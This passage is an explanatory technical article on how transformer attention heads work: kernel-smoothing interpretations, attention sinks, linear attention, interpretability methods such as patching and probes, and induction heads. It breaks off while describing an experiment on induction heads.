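# What transformer attention can implement: copying, keyed lookup and state tracking

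## Attention heads and how researchers study them

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Attention is the operation inside a transformer that brings information from earlier places in a text to where the model is working out the next word. Some requests require more of attention than others. A user might ask a model to repeat the string "7Q K4 M9". Another user might write that Ana has the red key and Ben has the blue key, then ask which key Ben has. A third might write that a coin lies under the left of three cups and that someone swaps the left cup with the middle one, then the middle cup with the right one, and ask where the coin is.

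The text already contains the answers to the first two requests. To repeat a string, the model has to find its place in the original and output whatever comes next. To answer the question about Ben, it has to find the entry that goes with a name. But the text doesn't include the coin's final position, which is on the right. To work that out, the model has to apply the two swaps in the right order, because reversing them would leave the coin in the middle.

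### The transformer layer

Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The division into tokens can be rather arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of several very small transformers, gives the example of a name like "Ralph", which is often one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then keeps one running vector for each position in the text, which researchers call the residual stream.

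Each layer of the model reads from the residual stream and adds something back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of language models, write the step as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (They leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.) Attn is the attention part. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. It does this at each position separately, so it can transform what is already at a position but cannot fetch anything from another one. Only attention moves information between positions.

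After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the current position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers could base its prediction only on the current token, so at best it could learn which word tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

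Since layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays available to later ones unless some component cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128. Different heads can therefore write to different parts of the stream without interfering. The number of layers is fixed (GPT-3 has 96) and does not grow with the length of the text.

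### What one head computes

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs together. Each head has its own matrices, and at every position it uses them to compute three vectors from the residual stream $x$: a query $q = W_Q x$, a key $k = W_K x$ and a value $v = W_V x$. The query sets what the position will match with, the key is what other positions can match it on, and the value is what it supplies if they do. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, give the output of a head at position $i$ as

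$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{n=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the query and key. The fraction on the right is the softmax function. It turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. When researchers say that a head "attends to" a position, they mean that $\alpha_{ij}$ is large there.

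If a query has a score of 2 with one position and 0 with two others, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output is mostly the first value with a noticeable amount of the other two mixed in. If the first score is 5 instead, its weight rises to about 0.99. The output is a weighted average in both cases. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* that one line of theory therefore treats attention as a kernel smoother, a statistical estimator that averages stored values according to similarity.

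The sum stops at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a position use information only from itself and earlier positions. If the question about Ben comes after the facts, the question's tokens can therefore use information from the facts, but the model processed the facts without access to the question.

The formula does not depend on word order, though. Shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the average that a head in the first layer returns. So models add position information separately, for example by adding a vector for each position to the queries and keys or by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position. Elhage and colleagues explain that if the position vectors are made of sine waves, moving along by a fixed number of places amounts to a rotation, so suitable query and key matrices can make a head attend to tokens at any chosen distance. Their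 one-layer models contained a few heads that worked mainly by position, including one that attended to either the current token or the one before it.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Elhage and colleagues also showed that a head splits into two halves. The query and key matrices occur only in the match scores, as the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and determine which positions get the weight. The value matrix occurs only in the product $W_O W_V$, where the output matrix $W_O$ writes the result back into the residual stream. This product determines what the head adds to the stream once the weights are fixed.

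The separation causes a kind of bug in one-layer models. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The query-key half makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The value-output half depends only on "keep", so it adds the same thing in both cases, favouring both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their models. Other heads or further layers can compensate, but one head alone cannot represent an interaction between all three words.

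In a second layer, the query and key at a position can depend on tokens at other positions, because a head in the first layer may already have written information about those tokens there. Researchers call a group of components that jointly carry out a computation a circuit. The best-known example in attention is the induction head, which uses information from a head in an earlier layer to find a previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

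### Why attention weights can mislead

Attention weights are easy to plot, and it's tempting to read the plot as an explanation: the head put 80% of its weight on this word, so this word produced the answer. The formula already shows a problem. What a position contributes is $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, and a large weight on a tiny value is still tiny. Direction matters too, since two contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone put these factors into one measure, the share of a head's output $o_i$ that comes from position $j$:

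$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value after multiplication by the output matrix. The shares add up to one, and a share can be negative.

They tested the measure on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by importance, set the values of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. With a good ranking, predictions should get much worse when the top-ranked tokens are removed and only slightly worse when the bottom-ranked ones are. Their own measure did best at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. However, the main comparison leaves out attention sinks, because deleting them disproportionately hurts the scores of the weight-based measures.

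Attention sinks are the most extreme case of the mismatch. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines them as tokens that receive exceptionally high attention while carrying little information, typically the first token of the text. In five models from three families, Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was 3 to 10 times smaller than a typical one in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports comparable figures for models that take images as well as text. In one group of these models, sinks in the image took 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the size of the output.

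Sinks can still matter. In Gemma-4, the same paper found the same attention pattern with values of ordinary size, and there the pattern did make a difference. Even a sink with a value near zero has an effect, because the weights must add up to one. If the sink gets a weight of 0.9, only 0.1 is left for all other positions, so the head's output is small. A large contribution to one head's output may also not affect the answer, because later layers can cancel it or not use it. To find out whether a position or head mattered for the answer, researchers have to change something inside the model and check how the answer is affected.

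### Ablation and patching

The crudest change is ablation. The experimenter replaces a component's activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero isn't a special value for an activation. If performance drops, the model's answers depended on something in that activation, but ablation doesn't reveal what. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an activation might carry the fact that the text is in English, that it concerns a location or that the landmark is the Colosseum, and removing any of these could spoil the answer.

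Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter replaces the activation with one from a different input, chosen so that only one thing differs. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the first pass runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The second runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark, and replacing it was enough to affect the answer. Researchers usually measure the effect by the gap between the logits of the two candidate answers, and they repeat the third pass for many layers and positions.

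Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Putting an activation from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a correct run tests whether the original is necessary. Each test can miss a component that matters. Suppose component C needs correct output from both A and B. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, so the sufficiency test misses A. If C needs correct output from only one of them, corrupting A alone in the correct run has no effect because B still works, so the necessity test misses A. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but these examples show that the output can stay unchanged even when the patched component matters.

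Real models contain such redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which normally do little but do part of the main head's work when an experimenter disables it. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost, so the main head looked much less important than it was.

Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, it will find components that handle the difference between the leaders but miss those that register that the answer should be a country, since this is true of both prompts. Different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could also lead to different interpretations, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which covers models of up to 6 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues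 say that circuits that researchers find this way typically explain only 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations, without changing the model. For the coin and cups, a researcher could collect activations at the last token of many puzzles, label each with the cup that hides the coin, and fit the probe. High accuracy on new puzzles would mean that a linear function can recover the coin's location from the activation.

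A probe can accurately predict a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. Barez and colleagues list several possible problems: the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may never read the information, or a complex enough probe may do the computation itself. A standard check for the last problem is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

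According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a model that predicts text efficiently will end up with internal variables that correlate with whatever generated the text, whether or not those variables affect what the model does. They count a variable as a representation only if it also plays a causal role in the model's behavior, and showing this requires an intervention.

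So researchers often combine a probe with an intervention. They can remove the probe's direction from the activation and see whether the model gets worse, or patch only that direction from one input to another. If the model's answer for the coin then changes to the other cup, the model was using at least part of what the probe read. If nothing changes, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

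### Three meanings of "can implement"

Someone who writes that attention "can implement" a task may mean that the task is expressible, meaning that some setting of the weights would perform it. They may instead mean that training finds such a setting, or that a pretrained language model (one trained on large amounts of general text) does the task this way.

These claims need different evidence. To show that a task is expressible, it's enough to write down the weights and check that they work. A proof that no weights work rules out all three claims, at least for the type of model and the text lengths it covers. Experiments are needed to test whether training finds a solution, but a failed run is only weak evidence against expressibility, since training may have missed weights that work. The claim about pretrained models needs patching or a similar method, because quite different mechanisms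 can give the same correct answers.

With sine-wave position vectors, one attention head can return the token exactly five places back by attending to that position and copying the token there, as the rotation argument above shows. Training on ordinary text might never produce this head, because the token five places back is seldom especially useful for predicting the next one, but training only on this task probably would. A pretrained model that gets the task right when a user asks might be using another method, such as numbering the tokens and looking up the right number.

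Trained models also do not always use what the architecture allows. Two heads in successive layers can act as a single "virtual" head, where the second moves information that the first has already moved. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads did not play a significant role in their small two-layer models. Mudarisov and colleagues similarly point out that theoretical results on what transformers can express do not describe which tokens a trained head selects.

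## Attention weights as kernel smoothing

The weighted average that an attention head computes is older than transformers. In 1964, E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey S. Watson independently proposed it as a way to estimate a function from examples. Suppose a statistician knows the outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of some function at the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and wants to guess the output at a new point $x$. She could report the output of the nearest known input, but that would ignore all the others. Nadaraya and Watson averaged all the outputs instead, giving more weight to those whose inputs were closer:

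$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{K(x, x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x, x_j)}\, y_i$$

The kernel $K$ measures similarity. It is never negative, and it is large when its two arguments are alike.

A textbook chapter, *Queries, Keys, and Values*, gives an example with known outputs of 10 at input 2 and 20 at input 5, and a new input of 4. With the kernel $K(x, x_i) = e^{-(x - x_i)^2}$, the similarities are $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-1}$, so the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95 and the estimate is about 19.5. An exact lookup would return nothing, since no stored input equals 4.

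The kernel's bandwidth, which is $\sigma$ in the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, determines how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The chapter fits 40 noisy points from a curve. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the estimate follows the noise in individual points, with $\sigma = 2$ it flattens towards the overall average, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ it stays close to the true curve except near the ends.

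### The four parts of an attention kernel

Tsai, Bai and colleagues pointed out in *Transformer Dissection* (2019) that attention has the same form. The new point is the query, the known inputs are the keys and the known outputs are the values. The kernel is $\exp(q \cdot k / \sqrt{d_h})$, and the softmax divides by the sum of the kernel values.

In the kernel-smoothing view, four choices define a version of attention. The feature space is the information being compared, which for text is each token's content and position. The kernel computes a similarity from these features. The value function determines what each position contributes to the average. The filtering function determines which positions the average includes, and in a language model it is the causal mask.

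The original transformer adds the position vector to the content vector and compares the sums. This means that the same matrices have to handle both, and that the score includes cross-terms between one token's content and another's position. Tsai and colleagues proposed multiplying two separate kernels instead:

$$k(x_q, x_k) = \exp\!\left(\frac{f_q W_F \cdot f_k W_F}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{t_q W_T \cdot t_k W_T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

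Here $f$ is the content, $t$ is the position and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions that the kernel compares. Each kernel is symmetric because it uses the same matrix for queries and keys. The kernels were tested on German-English translation and on predicting the text of Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. Translation was scored by BLEU (overlap with reference translations), and text prediction by perplexity (which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability).

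| How position enters the kernel | BLEU (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Added to content, as in the original transformer | 33.98 | 30.97 |
| Look-up table of relative distances | 34.12 | 27.56 |
| Product with an asymmetric position kernel, as in Transformer-XL | 33.62 | 24.10 |
| Product of two symmetric kernels | 34.71 | 24.28 |

The symmetric product did best on translation and nearly matched Transformer-XL, an earlier model, on WikiText-103 with a third fewer parameters in the attention layers. The drop in perplexity from about 31 to 24 is large. The translation scores are close, and Tsai and colleagues trained five models per setting but reported only the one with the best validation score, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is noise.

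Leaving out position information altogether reduced BLEU in translation from 34.71 to 14.47. On WikiText-103, it raised perplexity from 24.28 to 30.92, which is no worse than that of the original method with position vectors. A model without position vectors can still do this well because of the causal mask. The first position averages over one token, the second over two and so on, so the averages carry some information about order.

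Bunks, Dixon and Di Giorgi (2025), in *Composing Kernel Models with Self-Attention*, extended the idea of a separate position kernel by replacing the usual rotation of queries and keys with a set of kernels that decay with distance and repeat at regular intervals. They trained a small character-level model on the works of Charles Dickens. It predicted held-out text better than the version with rotations, but they had not yet tried it on a larger corpus or with ordinary tokens.

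### From dot products to distances

Attention compares a query and a key by their dot product, while a Gaussian kernel uses the distance between them. Since $\lVert q - k \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert k \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot k$, the two are closely related:

$$e^{q \cdot k} = e^{-\lVert q - k \rVert^2 / 2} \cdot e^{\lVert q \rVert^2 / 2} \cdot e^{\lVert k \rVert^2 / 2}$$

(Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$ only changes the bandwidth, to $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_h}$.) The first factor is a Gaussian in the distance. The second depends only on the query, so it appears in every term of the softmax, above and below the line, and cancels. The third differs from key to key and remains:

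$$\alpha_j = \frac{w_j\, e^{-\lVert q - k_j \rVert^2 / 2}}{\sum_n w_n\, e^{-\lVert q - k_n \rVert^2 / 2}}, \qquad w_j = e^{\lVert k_j \rVert^2 / 2}$$

So attention is a Gaussian smoother that gives extra weight to keys with large norms. In one dimension, a query at 1 is equally far from a key at 0 and a key at 2. A Gaussian smoother would give each key half the weight, but attention gives them 0.12 and 0.88. If all keys have the same norm, $w_j$ cancels as well and attention is exactly a Gaussian smoother.

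Ilin, Sushko and Krishna (2026) prove a more general form of this result in *DiScoFormer*. They also trained a transformer with about 800,000 parameters to estimate a probability density from a sample of points, which is a standard use of kernel methods. The average attention in its first layer closely matched Gaussian kernel weights. Individually, some heads attended to nearby points, one to distant points and others to points in a particular direction. Training can evidently produce kernel-like heads when the task calls for smoothing, but this is weak evidence about heads in language models, which have a very different task.

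### Where the analogy is loose

In Nadaraya-Watson regression, the inputs and outputs are data, and the statistician chooses the kernel. In attention, training shapes the keys, the values and the kernel. The key and value at each position are both projections of the same residual stream vector, and there are no measured outputs to compare the weighted average with.

The kernel is also asymmetric, although strictly a kernel has to be symmetric, as Tsai and colleagues acknowledge. Attention uses different matrices for queries and keys, so position A can match B strongly while B matches A weakly, and a position need not match itself. This is useful in language because, as *Queries, Keys, and Values* notes, a verb may need its subject, which is not a similar word and may be several tokens away.

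When Tsai and colleagues forced the two matrices to be equal, however, the results barely changed, with BLEU going from 33.98 to 33.78 and perplexity from 24.10 to 24.01. Asymmetry therefore made little difference to overall performance in these tests, but they didn't measure individual heads, some of which may still have depended on it.

The split into distance and length is also not unique. Doubling every query and halving every key changes the distances and the lengths of the keys, but leaves the dot products, and so the attention weights, unchanged. The Gaussian form is therefore a correct way to write the weights, but its distances depend on which matrices are chosen to represent the head.

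### Averaging and lookup

If all the scores are equal, each of the $n$ positions gets a weight of $1/n$ and the head returns the unweighted average of the values. If one score is far above the rest, the head returns almost exactly that position's value. Multiplying all the scores by a constant moves the result between these extremes, as changing the bandwidth does in kernel regression.

How far above the rest does the score have to be? Suppose the right position's score exceeds those of the other $n - 1$ positions by a logit margin $m$, and the others all have the same score. The right position's weight is

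$$p = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A weight of 99% requires a margin of about 11.5 in a context of 1,000 tokens and about 16.1 in one of 100,000. The required margin grows slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length, but if a head's margin stays at 11.5, its weight on the right position falls to about 50% at 100,000 tokens and 9% at a million.

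An attention weight of 50% on the right value may still be enough for a correct answer. If the other half is spread over thousands of values that point in different directions, those values partly cancel, and later layers might recover the right one. However, real distractors seldom have equal scores, and a few close matches can distort the output more than many poor ones.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that attention inevitably loses focus in long enough contexts. If the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores never exceeds $\delta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so the weights shrink towards zero as the number of tokens $n$ grows. A transformer with a finite vocabulary always has such a bound, because its embeddings come from a finite set and each layer maps bounded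 vectors to bounded vectors whatever the length of the text.

They also trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they doubled the size of the set. Attention in Gemma 2B, a pretrained language model from Google, also spread out as they asked for the maximum of longer lists.

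The theorem doesn't establish whether this matters at the lengths people use. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.8 for the heads of Gemma 7B. By the formula above, a head with that gap can put at most about 8% of its weight on any one position, so the typical head in this model averages over many positions. But the largest gap was 32.7, which by the same formula would allow 99% of the weight on one position in a context of more than a trillion tokens. At least one head could therefore in principle look up a single position at any practical length.

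One way to keep the softmax concentrated is to make the scores larger. Veličković and colleagues show that this requires large query and key matrices, which they argue encourage overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to get the top score. They suggest adjusting the scale of the scores while the model is running, which they call an ad hoc fix. Others replace the softmax. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) introduces a function designed to stay concentrated as the context grows. Models using it kept a much lower loss than standard models well beyond their training length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses a function that can confine the weight to a subset of positions, so irrelevant tokens need not take weight from relevant ones.

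### When a head has nothing to fetch

The softmax also causes a problem when a text contains nothing relevant to a head. The weights must add up to one, so the head cannot skip the text, and averaging over it would add unwanted material to the residual stream unless the values happen to cancel. The head can avoid this by putting most of the weight on a token whose value is close to zero, which would explain many of the attention sinks described in the previous section.

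In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that one simple task requires an attention sink. Each sequence starts with a fixed first token and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and at every other position it must output zero. As the error of a one-layer model goes to zero, its attention weight on the first token must approach one at every position except the trigger.

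The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero. Then the value matrix must map those tokens to almost zero. But the head uses the same matrix at the trigger, so it cannot output their average there, as the task requires. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs an attention layer that solves the task with no weight on the first token, by replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one. Trained models with and without softmax behaved as the theory predicts.

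Some heads in pretrained models do something similar to this task. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. The theorem doesn't cover all sinks, though, and models form them in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components, but architectures that lack any one of them still have sinks.

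Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found another way that sinks form in the Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward layer writes extremely large numbers into a few dimensions of certain tokens' vectors. After normalisation, these vectors are nearly the same whatever the text, so queries can reliably target them. However, the researchers could suppress the extreme numbers and keep the sinks by changing the normalisation. They also concluded that sinks help steer some heads towards nearby words, so sinks may do more than switch heads off.

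If sinks do serve to switch heads off, giving each head a proper switch should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this with a gate, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 on the head's output:

$$y'_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_\theta x_i) \odot y_i$$

The gate depends on the vector at the current position, and $\odot$ means it multiplies each dimension separately. In models with 15 billion parameters, the average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with the gate, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. A gate with a single number per head worked almost as well, with an average weight of 7.3% on the first token.

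The most informative variant limited the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could weaken a head but not turn it off. The first token still received 45.1% of the weight. It received 36.4% when the gate did not depend on the input, and 30.1% when all heads shared one gate. So the ability to turn off a particular head on a particular input removed the sink.

Gating also helped with long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained both versions on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the two scored nearly the same on RULER, a set of long-context tests (79.8 with gates and 79.5 without). After the researchers extended the context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the extension but offer no rigorous explanation. The review *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token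 Context?* (2026) accepts that sinks come from the fixed total of the weights, but points out that current models have different architectures and longer contexts than those in these experiments.

### Linear attention

With the exponential kernel, the model has to store all the keys and values so that it can compare each new query with every earlier key. According to *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a single head of GPT-2 small stores 131,072 numbers for a text of 1,024 tokens, and this amount grows in proportion to the text's length.

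A different kernel avoids this. Suppose that $K(q, k) = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where the feature map $\phi$ turns a vector into a list of $r$ numbers. Badiei Khuzani, Honnaiah and colleagues (2026), in *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers*, write out the result, which they credit to earlier work from 2020. The query no longer depends on $j$, so it moves outside the sums:

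$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \big(\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)\big)\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)} = \frac{S_i\, \phi(q_i)}{z_i \cdot \phi(q_i)}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \le i} v_j\, \phi(k_j)^\top, \quad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)$$

The matrix $S_i$ and the vector $z_i$ contain everything the head needs from earlier positions. When a new token arrives, the model adds $v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$ to the matrix and $\phi(k_i)$ to the vector, and can then discard the key and value. With 64 features and 64-dimensional values, each head stores 4,160 numbers, however long the text is. Researchers call this linear attention because the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square.

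The output is still a kernel-weighted average, but with a different kernel. No finite list of features reproduces $e^{q \cdot k}$ exactly, because its series expansion contains every power of $q \cdot k$. The square $(q \cdot k)^2$ has an exact finite feature map, made of all products of pairs of coordinates. When Tsai and colleagues replaced the exponential kernel with the squared one in ordinary attention, BLEU fell from 33.98 to 32.72 and perplexity worsened from 24.10 to 25.91. Training failed with the plain dot product, probably because it can be negative and a smoother needs positive weights.

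Badiei Khuzani and colleagues therefore use positive features and fit them to the task. In small two-layer models, their best feature map reached 81.9% on classifying film reviews by sentiment, against 80.5% for softmax attention. On recognising duplicate questions, the best one reached 79.1%, against 80.1% for softmax. A fixed-size memory becomes a limitation when a model has to recall many separate items, but these texts are short and barely test that.

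### "Just" kernel smoothing

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in an online notebook, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), that what researchers named attention around 2015 was a reinvention of the Nadaraya-Watson method. He finds the name misleading because human attention is selective and depends on a person's current state, whereas this operation gives some weight to every available vector and depends only on similarity. Multiple heads are smoothers with different kernels, whose outputs the model combines linearly. He still finds the results impressive, since people had worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything comparable.

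Kernel smoothing correctly describes one attention head. But a transformer applies smoothers to the results of other smoothers, with feed-forward layers in between, so it can do things that one smoother cannot. Shalizi first wrote that a language model has no mechanism for cross-reference between parts of its input. After readers objected, he added in January 2024 that he may have underestimated attention's ability to make such cross-references.

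Suppose a model is repeating the string "7Q K4 M9", where each group is one token, and has just output K4 for the second time. A head in the first layer can match this K4 with the earlier one, but the value at that earlier position comes from K4 alone. Any token could have followed K4, so the head can't return M9 from that value. It could find M9 by position, but only if the copy always began a fixed number of places after the original. An induction head can return M9 because a head in an earlier layer has already marked M9's position as coming after K4.

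## Copying from earlier text: induction heads and name copying

Suppose a model has to predict the next token in the text A B C A, where each letter is one token. If the text is repeating, the next token is B, and an induction head can find it with the help of a head in an earlier layer.

### The induction circuit

The earlier head attends, at every position, to the position just before it, so researchers call it a previous-token head. It copies the identity of the preceding token into directions of the residual stream that the current token's embedding doesn't use. Each position then holds two separate pieces of information:

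| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match score with the last A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | 8 |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | 0 |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | 0 |

The induction head computes its keys from the added information and its queries from the tokens themselves. The query at the last A therefore matches only the key at position 2. With the scores in the table, the softmax puts about 99.9% of the weight there. The values also come from the tokens, so the head fetches B and raises B's logit.

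In symbols, let $e(t)$ be the embedding of token $t$ and $p(t)$ the vector for "preceded by $t$". After the first layer, position $j$ holds $x_j$, and the induction head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $s_{ij}$:

$$x_j = e(t_j) + p(t_{j-1}), \qquad s_{ij} = e(t_i)^\top W\, p(t_{j-1})$$

The matrix $W$ comes from the head's query and key matrices. The head works if $W$ makes the score large whenever $t_{j-1}$ and $t_i$ are the same token. Elhage and colleagues, who described the circuit in 2021, call this key composition because the later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output.

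This construction needs more than one layer, because in the first layer the key at position 2 depends only on B and its position, not on the token before B. A one-layer model can still copy more crudely by attending to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in the training data and raising their probability. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model did a significant amount of copying. This cruder copying only works for pairs of tokens the model has learned to associate. Induction heads don't need these learned associations, and the ones in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times.

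If the current token A has occurred twice before, once followed by B and once by C, both positions match equally well and the induction head raises the probability of both. It then acts as a kernel smoother, treating each earlier token as an output and the token before it as the input. Matching more than one preceding token would often show which continuation is right. Some two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably to do this. If A has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

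To check that a trained model works this way, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each head in the second layer reads from each head in the first. They found significant composition only through the keys, and only with the previous-token head. A software bug affected their original diagram of these measurements, which they later corrected. They also examined the eigenvalues of the matrices for matching and copying. A matrix that maps each token to itself should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and both matrices did in every induction head. They treat this as strong evidence but not proof, since some matrices with positive eigenvalues lower the scores of certain tokens.

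Query composition can also produce the same behaviour. At the second A, a duplicate-token head in an earlier layer can attend to the first A and copy its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and uses the result as its query, so it attends to B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2. It requires position information in the residual stream, so models that encode position only by rotating queries and keys can't use it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) relates it to a psychological model of how people recall lists, in which remembering one item helps them recall its neighbours.

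### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, because both circuits produce the same attention pattern and large models are hard to analyse weight by weight. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

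*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) writes out the usual score for the first property. The model reads $N$ tokens twice in a row, and

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. For A B C A B C, the score is the average of the weight from the second A to the first B and the weight from the second B to the first C. A perfect induction head scores 1.

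The score measures only attention, so a head can have a high score while copying little. A high score also doesn't show that the model depends on the head.

### The abrupt change in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this gap in loss grew from less than 0.15 nats (units based on natural logarithms) to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. It then stayed about the same, and was similar for small and large models.

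Induction heads formed in the same period of training, and the training loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. In the one-layer model, induction heads never formed and in-context learning barely developed.

Individual predictions changed as one would expect if the models had begun to copy. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

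However, something else that forms at the same time could be responsible. For example, the models might be learning to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

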